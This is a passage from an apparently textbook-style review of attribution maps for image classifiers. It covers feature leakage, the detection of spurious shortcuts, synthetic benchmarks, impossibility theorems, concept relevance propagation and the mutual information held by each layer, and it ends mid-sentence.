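An MLP and a ResNet-18 reached 99.99 per cent accuracy on new images. When Shah and colleagues set every pixel of the null block to zero, the predictions stayed the same for almost every image. The predictions therefore depended on the digit, yet the gradient maps of both networks also highlighted the null block. The maps of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit.

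Shah and colleagues call their explanation feature leakage, meaning that a map for one image also highlights places where only other images have evidence. If the digit is at the bottom, the map highlights the top too, because other images have their digit there. To test this, they made a second dataset, BlockMNIST-Top. Its blocks have the same content as before, but the digit is always on top, so other images have no evidence at the bottom that could leak into the map. On this dataset, the gradient maps of ordinary networks highlighted the digit and suppressed the null block.

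They also proved that leakage can occur in a simplified version of the task. In its smallest form, an image is a list of ten numbers. One of the first five, chosen at random, equals the class (+1 or −1), and the other nine are zero. The last five places never contain a signal. A simple classifier for this task adds up the first five numbers:

S = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅

For the image (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), S is 1 and the classifier is right. For every image, the gradient of S is 1 at each of the first five places and 0 at each of the last five, so it shows where a signal could affect the score, but not where the signal is in this image.

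A linear classifier like this one has the same gradient for every image. A network with a hidden layer of ReLUs can have a different gradient for each image, but its gradient may still not show which place contains the signal. Earlier work had shown that if training by gradient descent converges, it converges to a max-margin classifier, which makes its smallest score in favour of the correct class as large as possible for a given size of weights. For networks with one hidden layer and an unlimited number of units, Shah and colleagues proved that this task has a max-margin classifier whose gradient is equally large at every place that can contain the signal and zero everywhere else. The result still holds with a small amount of noise. The theorem does not show that every max-margin classifier behaves this way, but a trained network with 10,000 hidden units did give equal weight to all five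 places.

Multiplying the gradient by the input would solve the problem in the list of ten numbers, where every place without the signal contains a zero, but not in BlockMNIST, because the null block contains a drawing. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) also reports substantial leakage when integrated gradients are applied to an accurate BlockMNIST classifier. Correcting the model with a single cleaned image markedly reduced the leakage without lowering accuracy. The leakage therefore comes partly from the trained network, so a better formula for the map may not remove all of it.

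### Why adversarial training helps

The list of ten numbers also shows how adversarial training can reduce leakage. Suppose that an attacker may change each number by up to 0.35, the limit that Shah and colleagues used for this task. For an image of class +1, the attacker can lower all five numbers in the sum, which reduces the score from 1 to 1 − 5 × 0.35 = −0.75 and reverses the decision. A classifier can resist this attack by ignoring small values:

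S = Σ [ReLU(xᵢ − 0.35) − ReLU(−xᵢ − 0.35)], summed over i = 1, …, 5

After the attack, the signal is still at least 0.65 and contributes at least 0.3. The other numbers are at most 0.35 in size and contribute nothing, so the decision does not change. The gradient on the original image is now 1 at the signal and 0 everywhere else, because a slight change at an empty place no longer affects the score.

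The adversarially trained networks in the experiment had gradients of this kind. Shah and colleagues leave open how the mechanism works in BlockMNIST, where the inputs are images rather than single numbers. Adversarial training also produces a different classifier, so a clear map of the robust network doesn't show which pixels the ordinary network used.

### Signals the user does not expect

In BlockMNIST, the researcher knows what to look for, but a developer usually wants a map to reveal a shortcut that nobody suspected. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this case in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dog breeds. They added a signal to the training images of one class, such as a hospital tag on the hand X-rays of children before puberty. The other signals were vertical stripes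 and a blurred background.

To confirm that a network relied on the signal, they added it to images that lacked it and that the network had assigned to another class. The spurious score is the share of these images that the network then assigned to the signal's class. They counted networks with a score above 0.85 as spurious, and networks with a score below 0.1 for every class and all three signals as normal.

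If a network relies on the tag, the ideal map highlights only the tag. For images with a tag, the table shows how closely the maps matched this ideal, measured by the similarity index SSIM. As a rule of thumb, the paper treats values from 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate similarity and values above 0.75 as high similarity.

| Method | Hand X-rays, network relies on tag | Hand X-rays, network ignores tag | Dogs, network relies on tag | Dogs, network ignores tag |
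|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

All four methods highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but they also did so when the network ignored it. For dog breeds, the gradient map was even closer to the tag-only ideal when the network ignored the tag. A user who sees a highlighted tag could easily conclude, wrongly, that the network relies on it. The results for stripes were similar. None of the methods reliably revealed reliance on the blurred background. Even a map that highlights the background would not show the user that the network relies on the blur.

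A user who does not know about the tag may also have only untagged images, and the maps for those images showed no sign of the tag. For hand X-rays, the gradient maps of spurious and normal networks differed, with an average SSIM of 0.37, but a user with a single network has no normal network to compare it with.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend using a dog-breed classifier. About half of the participants had trained a model before. For spurious networks, the median rating was 4 without any explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, whether or not they had received a warning about spurious signals. Only participants who had received the warning and used TCAV clearly rejected the spurious network, with a median rating of 2. TCAV measures how strongly a class score depends on a concept that the user specifies.

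The paper recommends using maps to confirm a suspicion. The developer should choose images that contain the suspected signal and compute the map for the class the signal belongs to. Given the false alarms, the spurious score is a stronger check because it measures whether adding the signal changes the decision.

### Watermarks with and without a meaning

In a well-known success for LRP, a map highlighted a photographer's watermark that was more common in pictures of horses than in pictures of cars. Clark and colleagues asked whether the map would have highlighted the watermark even if it had been equally common in both. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs in three settings. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared in 80 per cent of the dog pictures and 20 per cent of the cat pictures. In the second, it appeared in half of the pictures of each animal, and in the third, no picture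 had it.

The networks from the first setting relied on the watermark. Their AUROC, the probability of giving a random dog picture a higher "dog" score than a random cat picture, was 0.92 on images with the same imbalance and 0.79 on images with the balanced watermark. If the maps reflected this reliance, they should have given the watermark much more importance in the first setting than in the others.

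In all three settings, pixels in the watermarked area received about twice the average importance when the watermark was present, and about the average when it was absent. The presence of the watermark in the test image explained 45 to 67 per cent of the variation in this ratio, depending on the method, whereas its role in training (informative or balanced) explained only 2 to 3 per cent. Clark and colleagues concluded that the maps mainly reflected how much a feature stood out. When they reversed the colour encoding so that dark pixels had the high values, Gradient SHAP (a relative of integrated gradients) and one variant of LRP gave the watermark less importance.

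Some of the highlighting may still have been faithful. A network that has never seen a watermark can react to one, and the AUROC of these networks fell from 0.90 to 0.85 on images with the unbalanced watermark. In the balanced setting, the watermark may have acted as a suppressor. The analysis also discarded the signs of the attributions, which can be the part that changes with training. Even so, a highlighted watermark is poor evidence that the network has learned a shortcut if the watermark is highlighted about as strongly when it is uninformative.

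### Training a second classifier to read the maps

Maps may contain information about a shortcut even when people cannot see it. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) responded to Adebayo and colleagues by using a classifier instead of a person to read the maps. They trained 100 networks that relied on a spurious signal and 100 that did not, then computed integrated-gradient maps for both groups. They trained the classifier to tell the groups apart using the maps of 70 networks from each. The Explainer Divergence Score is the classifier's accuracy on the maps of the remaining 60 networks, where 0.5 corresponds to guessing.

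The score has a basis in information theory. For an ideal second classifier, the average loss in bits would be

loss = 1 − D

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two groups of maps. D is 0 if the groups have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. The trained classifiers often fell short of this ideal, so Cardozo and colleagues reported accuracy instead.

The tests used three signals and two collections of simple computer-generated shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes. The columns headed "unrelated images" cover the hardest case, in which the image contains no signal and belongs to a class that never had one.

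| Signal | dSprites, all images | dSprites, unrelated images | 3dshapes, all images | 3dshapes, unrelated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small square | 0.799 | 0.590 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stripe | 0.831 | 0.689 | 0.996 | 0.997 |
| Noise over the whole image | 0.717 | 0.610 | 0.987 | 0.984 |

On 3dshapes, the second classifier identified the spurious networks almost perfectly, even from maps of images unrelated to the signal. Cardozo and colleagues saw no obvious clue in those maps.

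They also criticised the earlier similarity measures. In a test with artificial maps, they compared the maps of spurious and normal networks on images without the signal. The similarity was 0.991 for an ideal method and 0.996 for one that produced random noise, so the measure hardly separated the two methods. Their Explainer Divergence Scores were 0.823 and 0.512, respectively.

The reply shows that information is present, but it does not give a developer a way to find an unknown shortcut. Training the second classifier requires many networks that rely on the signal, so someone must already know what the signal is. The two groups of networks were also trained on different images, so the shortcut may not be the only reason their maps differ.

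Other researchers look for patterns across many maps without using a classifier whose evidence is known. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) tabulated the average importance of each image segment and detected shortcuts that occurred in only a small fraction of images. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) correlated the importance rankings of regions across a whole dataset. Its motivating example is brain scans, from which networks can classify a patient's sex even though clinicians generally cannot identify the features involved.

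### A patch that is missing from the test image

A classifier can also make a mistake because something is absent. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) trained a ResNet-18 to tell sheep from cows. They added a red square to the bottom right corner of the sheep images in the training set but left the test images unaltered. The network learned to recognise sheep by the square, so it often classified sheep without one as cows. The Grad-CAM map for one of these mistakes mainly highlighted the sheep, which did not show that the missing square was the cause.

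They found the cause by examining the training images. Let L be the loss for one image, and let its gradient describe how each weight of the network would have to change to reduce that loss. The influence of a training image on a test image is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

influence = cos(∇L(training image), ∇L(test image))

A value near 1 means that a training step on one image would also reduce the loss on the other. The most influential training images showed sheep with the red square. Bacha and George then computed the gradient of the influence with respect to the pixels of a training image, and the resulting map of that image highlighted the square.

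A small example shows why most maps of the test image miss the square. Let p be 1 if the square is present and 0 if not, and let w stand for the visible wool. Suppose the sheep logit is 4p + w and the cow logit is always 2. A sheep with w = 1 and no square has a sheep logit of 1, so the network classifies it as a cow. With the square, the sheep logit would be 5. Gradient times input, integrated gradients from a baseline of zero and occlusion with zeros all give p an attribution of 0 and w an attribution of 1. Integrated gradients would give p an attribution of −4 if the baseline were the same sheep with the square, but choosing that baseline requires knowing about the square.

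The plain gradient is 4 for p, so a map can sometimes highlight the place where evidence is missing. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a network trained on pictures in which every car had a white marker in the top left corner. The network's Grad-CAM map still peaked in that corner in 92 per cent of the test images without a marker, and a simpler saliency map did so in 56 per cent. Clark and colleagues, however, found that the empty watermark area received only average importance. The difference between these findings may depend on whether the units that detect the marker still respond to small changes when the marker is absent. A map can at most highlight the empty corner, so the training images are needed to identify what used to be there.

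The evidence for the training-image method is still limited. The sheep experiment used a few pictures and compared the method only with Grad-CAM. A follow-up on CIFAR-10 varied the share of dog pictures with a patch in training, and the method gave the patch more importance as that share grew. However, its test images were ships with the patch added, so it did not measure how often the method finds a patch that is missing from the test image.

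### Synthetic benchmarks

Two benchmarks from 2026 establish the right answer in different ways. Domeniconi and colleagues made only the object informative. They placed circles, squares and triangles, either filled or empty, on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. All six classes had the same distribution of backgrounds, and the test backgrounds did not appear in training. Four networks reached about 99 per cent accuracy, so their evidence must have come from the shapes. They may not have used every pixel of a shape, since one corner may be enough to tell a triangle from a circle. A map that highlights only that corner would then be faithful but match the full shape poorly.

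They used the dataset mainly to check the tests that researchers apply when the right answer is unknown. For ten map methods, they compared each test's scores with the similarity between the map and the true shape. Average Drop, a common test that keeps only the highlighted regions and measures the loss of confidence, agreed least with this similarity. ROAD, which fills in missing pixels from their neighbours, agreed much better. A combined score that adds measures of a map's compactness and stability to ROAD did best on the shapes, but only about as well as ROAD on a second dataset. On ImageNet photographs, Average Drop also gave a good score to a map with the same value at almost every pixel.

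Miró-Nicolau and colleagues obtained the right answer from the model itself. They adapted FunnyBirds, a 2023 collection of computer-generated birds whose classes differ in parts such as the beak, wings and tail. The true importance of a part is the fall in the output when the part disappears:

importance of part j = f(image) − f(image without part j)

The training images include birds with missing parts, so removing a part does not create an unusual image for the network, and the software can show exactly what lies behind each part. This avoids the main problem with removal tests on photographs. The new version reduces the birds to black-and-white silhouettes in 47 classes, and a ResNet-50 classified them fairly well.

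The first column of results below measures how much a map's distribution of importance overlaps with the true distribution. The second measures how well the map separates relevant pixels from randomly chosen ones. RISE averages random masks, weighting each by the output it produces, while LIME and KernelSHAP hide random segments of the image and fit a simple model to the resulting outputs.

| Method | Overlap with true importance (1 is perfect) | Separation from random pixels (0.5 is chance) |
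|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.380 | 0.510 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | 0.555 |
| Gradient | 0.378 | 0.500 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.573 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.848 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.932 |

No method recovered the true importance well. LIME and KernelSHAP separated the bird from the background because they first divide the image into segments, but they did not distribute importance correctly among the parts. The differences in overlap are too small to rank the methods, since the scores varied greatly between images. For integrated gradients, the standard deviation (0.430) was larger than the mean.

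The standard also depends on one definition of importance. When either of two parts is sufficient for the decision, as with the two headlights, removing one part at a time gives neither any importance. If integrated gradients divide the credit between them, the benchmark would count that as an error. A low score therefore combines real mistakes with differences in how importance is defined.

Results from these benchmarks carry over only partly to natural images. Domeniconi and colleagues note that their shapes lack the variety of natural scenes, and Miró-Nicolau and colleagues regard synthetic tests as a complement to tests on real data. Success transfers less well than failure because, when the informative feature is also the most conspicuous one, a method can find it by highlighting whatever stands out, as Clark and colleagues warn about earlier demonstrations. Failure on a simple image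 with known evidence is harder to dismiss, although a method could fail on silhouettes for reasons that do not apply to photographs. Building an equally reliable benchmark from photographs is difficult because removing a real bird's wing, for example, requires guessing what is behind it.

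## What cannot be inferred from a map

A map that passes every test so far can still be misread. Users often take a positive attribution to mean that raising the pixel's value will raise the score. For a large group of methods, including integrated gradients, this inference is not justified in general, as a function with a single input can show.

### The same attribution for opposite behaviour

Let the baseline be 0 and the input be 1, and compare two functions:

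f(x) = x

h(x) = 3x up to x = 2/3, and 4 − 3x beyond it

The second function, h, rises to 2 at x = 2/3 and then falls to 1 at x = 1. Both functions increase by 1 between the baseline and the input, so any complete method must give the only input an attribution of 1 in both cases. Integrated gradients gets this value for h by averaging its slopes: 3 × 2/3 − 3 × 1/3 = 1. Near x = 1, however, a small increase in x raises f and lowers h.

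An input can also have zero attribution when the function is sensitive to it. The function k(x) = max(x, 1 − x) equals f above x = 1/2, so it responds to small changes there in the same way. But its value at the baseline is 1 instead of 0, so its attribution is 0.

| Function | Value at 0 | Value at 1 | Attribution | Slope at 1 | Value at 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
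| h | 0 | 1 | 1 | −3 | 0.7 |
| k | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.1 |

### The theorem and its premises

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that the same problem arises with any number of inputs. Their theorem has four premises:

- The method is complete. If the baseline is a collection of images, the attributions add up to the difference from the average output for that collection.
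- The method is linear. If a model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone.
- The feature can vary around its present value, and at least part of the baseline lies outside the range of values the user is asking about.
- The class of possible models is rich. For any behaviour near the image, it contains models that behave that way there and continue elsewhere as simple piecewise linear functions. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy this premise.

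Integrated gradients are complete and linear, and so is SHAP, which averages the effect of adding a feature to different subsets of the others.

Suppose a user wants to decide between behaviour A (the score rises as a pixel gets brighter) and behaviour B (it falls), using only the attributions. Let p(A) be the probability that the user's rule gives the right answer for a model with behaviour A, in the worst case over all such models, and define p(B) in the same way. Then

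p(A) + p(B) ≤ 1

Tossing a coin already achieves 0.5 + 0.5, and always answering "A" achieves 1 + 0. For any behaviour near the image and any number, the proof constructs a model in the class that behaves that way and has that number as the feature's attribution. The construction keeps the function fixed near the image and changes it further away, as in h, until its values at the baseline produce the required total. A rule that uses only the attribution therefore cannot separate an A-model from a B-model with the same number.

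### Which questions remain open

Bilodeau and colleagues use the theorem to show that one cannot infer from a positive attribution whether raising a feature increases the output more than lowering it does, or from an attribution of zero whether the output responds to the feature at all.

The theorem concerns the worst case over a whole class of models, and attributions might be more reliable for a particular trained network. For a linear model, attributions do give the right direction once the user allows for the sign of the difference between the input and the baseline. But the problem also occurs with functions as simple as axⁿ − x, which Bilodeau and colleagues studied with the coefficient a drawn at random from a normal distribution. For suitable baselines, the attribution at x = 1 had the opposite sign to the slope in a quarter to a half of cases.

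The plain gradient is not complete, so the theorem does not apply to it. The slope gives the right direction for a small enough change, as the table shows, but it can fail for larger changes, as it does when a function saturates.

Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of three image collections (MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10) and varied single pixels by up to 10 per cent of their range. Integrated gradients, SHAP, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME all performed about as well as guessing on both questions. On tables of data with few features, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better than guessing, possibly because the models were simpler. The image test is harsh because a single pixel rarely matters much and users usually look at whole regions. The theorem extends to groups of features, but the experiment did not test them.

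A more reliable approach is to run the model on changed inputs. Suppose the output cannot change faster than L per unit of the feature, and the user wants to detect a change of at least ε within a distance δ. The user tries n random values in that range and reports an effect if the output changes by more than ε. This never gives a false alarm for a model that ignores the feature, and it detects a real effect with probability

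1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

If Lδ is ten times ε, ten queries have about an 89 per cent chance of detecting the effect, and 20 queries have about a 99 per cent chance. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten watermark pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that detecting a 1 per cent change in output with over 90 per cent probability takes about 20,000 queries. Most of these are needed to cover every combination of pixel values. A developer who only wants to know whether removing a particular watermark changes the decision needs one extra query, though the result then depends on what replaces the watermark.

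### Rebuilding attribution from simple functions

One response to the theorem is to give up completeness. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, argue that the usual axioms are too restrictive. They consider methods that are complete, give zero to any feature that never affects the output, and treat a weighted sum of models as the weighted sum of their maps. For a smooth model, they prove that every such method gives

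aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂S(x) / ∂xᵢ + remainder

The first term is gradient times input, measured from the baseline. If the method also responds smoothly to changes in the model, the remainder is at most C · d · M / 2, where d is the number of inputs, M is the greatest curvature of the score and C is a constant of the method. With 150,528 inputs, this bound is loose unless the score is almost linear, so the maps may still differ a lot.

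Taimeskhanov and Garreau keep only the rule about weighted sums and start from the simplest functions they can find. With two inputs between 0 and 1, such a function equals 1 inside a rectangle and 0 outside. The first input gets an attribution if its value lies within the rectangle's horizontal range, and the size of that attribution is the rectangle's height. A tall rectangle hardly restricts the second input, so the first matters more. Sums of many small rectangles can approximate any continuous function. Adding up their attributions and letting the rectangles shrink gives

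attribution of x₁ = ∫₀¹ f(x₁, y) dy

This is the average output when x₁ keeps its value and the other input varies. Other starting rules give other weighted averages of the model's output, so choosing a method means choosing the weights. For ReLU networks, the integral becomes a sum over the regions where the network is linear.

Applying the formula to min(x₁ + x₂, 1) at (1, 1) shows what is lost by dropping the other axioms. Both inputs get 1, but a third input that the function ignores gets 5/6, the average output over all inputs. An input's attribution is meaningful only in comparison with that average. With a single input, the rule returns the output, so f, h and k would all get 1. Different weights can be more informative, since positive weights just above the present value and negative weights just below it would show whether the output rises or falls as the input increases. Users must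 therefore choose which question to ask, and the weights make that choice explicit. The paper's results on optimal weights mainly concern linear models whose important features are already known.

### Equally good models with different rankings

Another common inference goes from one network's map to the task itself: if the network relies on a feature, the feature must be important for recognising the class. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, examine this inference when features are correlated. They rank features by their importance to a model overall, for example by the average size of their SHAP values, and would like the ranking to have three properties:

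- Faithful: if a model gives feature j more importance than feature k, the ranking puts j first.
- Stable: the same ranking applies to every model obtained by retraining.
- Complete: the ranking decides every pair. This is unrelated to attributions adding up to the change in output.

The proof's main premise is that for any two features j and k in a correlated group, one model relies more on j and another relies more on k. A complete ranking has to put one above the other, say j above k. If the ranking is also stable, it puts j above k for all models, including the one that relies more on k, so it is not faithful to that model.

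Suppose the left and right headlights are always both visible in the training pictures. One network may recognise cars by the left headlight and another by the right, with the same accuracy. More generally, if swapping two features leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, swapping them inside a model produces an equally accurate model that ranks the two features in the opposite order. Neighbouring pixels are correlated but seldom perfectly interchangeable. For neural networks, Caraker and colleagues establish the result only on the condition that training makes one feature in each group dominant. Their survey found unstable rankings in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets, but it covered decision-tree models trained by gradient boosting, not image networks.

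The theorem still allows a ranking of features by one fixed model's own attributions to be faithful and, if there are no ties, complete, but that ranking need not apply to another model. This is a problem for a scientist looking for the features that identify a disease, though not for a developer checking a finished network. Averaging attributions over many trained models gives a more stable ranking, with ties between interchangeable features, but that ranking no longer describes any one network.

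*Signal or noise?* compares attribution maps from networks that classify electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The networks differed only in their random starting point and all performed well, but the average correlation between their maps was just 0.52. Equally accurate networks can compute different functions, so the differences between the maps do not prove that any of them was wrong.

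A highlighted feature may be a suppressor, which is a feature that has no association with the class on its own. According to *Explainable AI needs formalization*, integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, SHAP and LIME all assign importance to such features.

### A place, not a property

Even for one fixed network, a map shows where the evidence is but not what it is. *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari, 2023) compares classifiers for "big nose" and "pointy nose" that share all their weights except those in the last layer. In the paper's example, gradients, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation all highlight the nose for both classifiers, so the maps do not reveal that the classifiers respond to it in opposite ways.

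Cohen and colleagues found the difference by changing the picture. An autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a code and reconstructs it, let them alter the face while keeping it realistic. They moved the code in the direction that lowered one classifier's output, usually until it had fallen by 0.6, and ran the other classifier on the new face:

relative change = change in the other classifier's output / change in the first classifier's output

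Lowering the "pointy nose" output raised the "big nose" output by almost as much, with an average relative change of −0.86. In the other direction, the average was −0.42. The method can miss features that the autoencoder cannot change, but it shows what a change to the nose does, which the shared location does not.

Maps of medical signals have the same ambiguity. *Signal or noise?* describes a map that highlights the T-wave, a bump in the electrocardiogram after each heartbeat. The classifier might be using the wave's height, its shape or the interval that ends with it.

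### Splitting a map by hidden channel

Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, try to recover the missing property from inside the network. Concept relevance propagation, or CRP, starts like layer-wise relevance propagation but pauses at a hidden layer. It keeps the relevance of one channel (another name for a feature map), sets the relevance of all other channels to zero, and then continues down to the pixels:

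Rᵢ(channel c) = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) · Rⱼ, summed over the units j in channel c

The small network used earlier to explain relevance propagation had a logit of 5, with relevances of 2 for h₁ and 3 for h₂. If each hidden unit counts as a channel, the split under the z-rule is as follows:

| Relevance kept | x₁ | x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ only | 6 | −4 | 2 |
| h₂ only | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Both (ordinary map) | 7 | −2 | 5 |

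The second input contributes negatively to the class logit through h₁ and positively through h₂, but the ordinary map shows only the net result. The values in each partial map sum to that channel's contribution to the logit.

Achtibat and colleagues identify what a channel responds to by collecting the images in which it is most relevant to a prediction, rather than those that activate it most, because a strongly active channel may contribute little to the output. For a photograph of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, the ordinary map highlighted mainly the black eye and a red stripe on the head. Using CRP, they found channels for red spots and black eyes in those areas, but the most relevant property was a dotted texture on the bird's body.

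Channels with similar activations can also have opposite roles. Several channels in one network responded to buttons on both laptops and remote controls. The channels for round buttons counted in favour of "remote control" and against "laptop", while a channel for keyboard keys did the reverse.

These names are the researchers' descriptions of the collected images. A channel may respond to several things. One that responded to watermarks also responded to a puma's whiskers and to spiders' webs. Several channels may also represent one property together. CRP also has the weaknesses of the propagation rule it uses. With the z-plus rule, maps for different channels could become similar in the lower layers, just as maps for different classes do.

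Achtibat and colleagues ran a user study with 25 people per method. They used two networks, one that relied on a black border around the picture and one that did not. Participants had to decide whether the border had influenced the prediction.

| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| CRP with example images | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
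| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

Participants who saw integrated gradients did little better than guessing but reported the highest confidence in their answers. All participants knew to look for the border, so the study does not show that CRP helps people discover an artefact they don't already suspect.

### AND, OR and XOR

One number per pixel cannot show how pieces of evidence combine. For two inputs that are each 0 or 1, AND requires both to be 1, OR requires at least one, as in the headlights example, and XOR requires exactly one. Smooth versions of these rules are x₁x₂, x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ and x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂. The table gives the results at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0).

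| Rule | Output | Integrated gradients | Output without one input | Output without both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| OR | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| XOR | 0 | (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | −2 |

AND and OR have the same map, so a user cannot tell whether the classifier needs both inputs or just one. For XOR, both attributions are zero, although removing either input reverses the output. The last column contains a score for the pair, which separates all three rules:

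interaction = f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0)

In *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) tested 14 attribution methods on small convolutional networks and transformers. They built 21 datasets from AND, OR and XOR gates and added inputs that had no effect on the correct answer. Their main results cover only networks that classified every example correctly. For each method, they chose whichever treatment of negative scores worked best, then counted the examples in which a needed input scored below the highest-scoring irrelevant one.

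| Method | Examples with a needed input ranked too low |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 26.4% |
| DeepLIFT | 32.2% |
| KernelSHAP | 45.2% |
| Grad-CAM | 46.5% |

These figures weight both classes equally. No method always ranked the needed inputs correctly, even on datasets with only one type of gate, and all did poorly on XOR. Some of the errors may come from the networks. A network can classify every example correctly even if an irrelevant input slightly shifts its logits, and a faithful map would then give that input some importance.

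Schwenke and Atzmueller expect XOR to be rare in photographs, because a dog in the picture does not rule out a cat. They consider combinations of AND and OR much more typical, because an object needs several parts together, but each part can appear in many forms and places. The ambiguity between AND and OR is therefore more serious for image classifiers.

Scores for pairs of inputs can show interactions that a map of individual scores leaves ambiguous, but they take a lot of computation. An image with 150,528 input values has more than 11 billion pairs, and detecting an XOR of n inputs requires scores for groups of n. Dividing the image into a few regions makes the calculation feasible, but the scores then describe interactions between regions, not between the pixels within them.

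## How much information each layer keeps about the image and the class

Researchers can track evidence from the pixels to the logits by measuring how much information, usually mutual information, each layer's state holds about the image and about its class. By the data processing inequality, class information cannot increase from one layer to the next, although the amount that a simple classifier can extract may increase.

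### Why class information cannot grow

Let Y be the class of an image drawn at random, and let p(y) be the probability of class y. The uncertainty about the class, in bits, is its entropy:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) · log₂ p(y)

With ten equally common classes the entropy is 3.32 bits, and with 1,000 it is 9.97 bits. Let T be a layer state, and let H(Y | T) be the average uncertainty that remains for someone who knows T. Mutual information is the difference:

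I(Y; T) = H(Y) − H(Y | T)

This is an average over a whole collection of images, whereas an attribution map describes a single image.

Now take two successive layer states, T₁ and T₂. There are two ways to split the class information that they hold together:

I(Y; T₁, T₂) = I(Y; T₁) + I(Y; T₂ | T₁)

I(Y; T₁, T₂) = I(Y; T₂) + I(Y; T₁ | T₂)

The network computes T₂ from T₁ alone, so T₂ adds nothing for someone who already knows T₁, and the last term of the first line is zero. Therefore

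I(Y; T₁) = I(Y; T₂) + I(Y; T₁ | T₂) ≥ I(Y; T₂)

This result is the data processing inequality. The term I(Y; T₁ | T₂) is the class information lost between the two layers, and it cannot be negative. The same argument applies to every step from the image X to the last layer, and to information about the image as well as the class:

I(Y; X) ≥ I(Y; T₁) ≥ I(Y; T₂) ≥ …

H(X) ≥ I(X; T₁) ≥ I(X; T₂) ≥ …

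*Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2017) applied these chains to neural networks by treating each whole layer as a single variable. The inequality does not hold for parts of a layer. In a vision transformer, the class token starts out the same for every image, so it has no information about the class until attention brings some in from the patch tokens, although all 197 tokens together cannot gain any. Likewise, a layer inside a block with a skip connection may hold less class information than the block's output, because the skip connection carries some of that information past the layer.

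A classifier's accuracy sets a minimum for the class information in every layer. For M equally common classes and an accuracy of a, Fano's inequality gives

I(Y; T) ≥ log₂ M − h(a) − (1 − a) · log₂(M − 1)

where h(a) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability a. With ten classes and an accuracy of 96.93 per cent, every layer must hold at least 3.03 of the 3.32 bits. Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, cites a study that reported this accuracy for a digit classifier but estimated only about 1 bit in its last layer, so the estimate must have been poor. The reverse inference fails too. A layer may hold all the class information while the layers after it cannot extract it.

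### XOR and usable information

The pixels are not the best place to read the class, even though layers can only lose class information. The XOR rule shows why. Suppose the input is two bits, with all four combinations equally common, and the class is 1 when exactly one bit is 1. The input determines the class, so it holds the full 1 bit of class information.

A linear reader computes a score s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b and answers "1" when the score is positive. Whatever the weights,

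s(0, 0) + s(1, 1) = s(0, 1) + s(1, 0)

To be right every time, the reader would need two positive scores on the right and none on the left, which would make the sums unequal. It can therefore get at most three of the four cases right, or 75 per cent. Now add a hidden layer with two units, h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1):

| Input | Class | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ − 2h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
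| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The last column is a linear function of the hidden layer and equals the class, so a linear reader is now 100 per cent accurate. Information about the class stays at 1 bit, while information about the input falls from 2 bits to 1.5 because (0, 1) and (1, 0) produce the same hidden state. The layer has removed a distinction that doesn't affect the class and made the class easier to read.

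Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a quantity that captures this change. They first fix a family V of permitted readers, each of which turns a state t into probabilities f[t](y) for the classes. The remaining uncertainty is the smallest average loss that any reader in the family can achieve:

H_V(Y | T) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[T](Y)

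Usable information is the reduction in this loss compared with the best reader that sees nothing:

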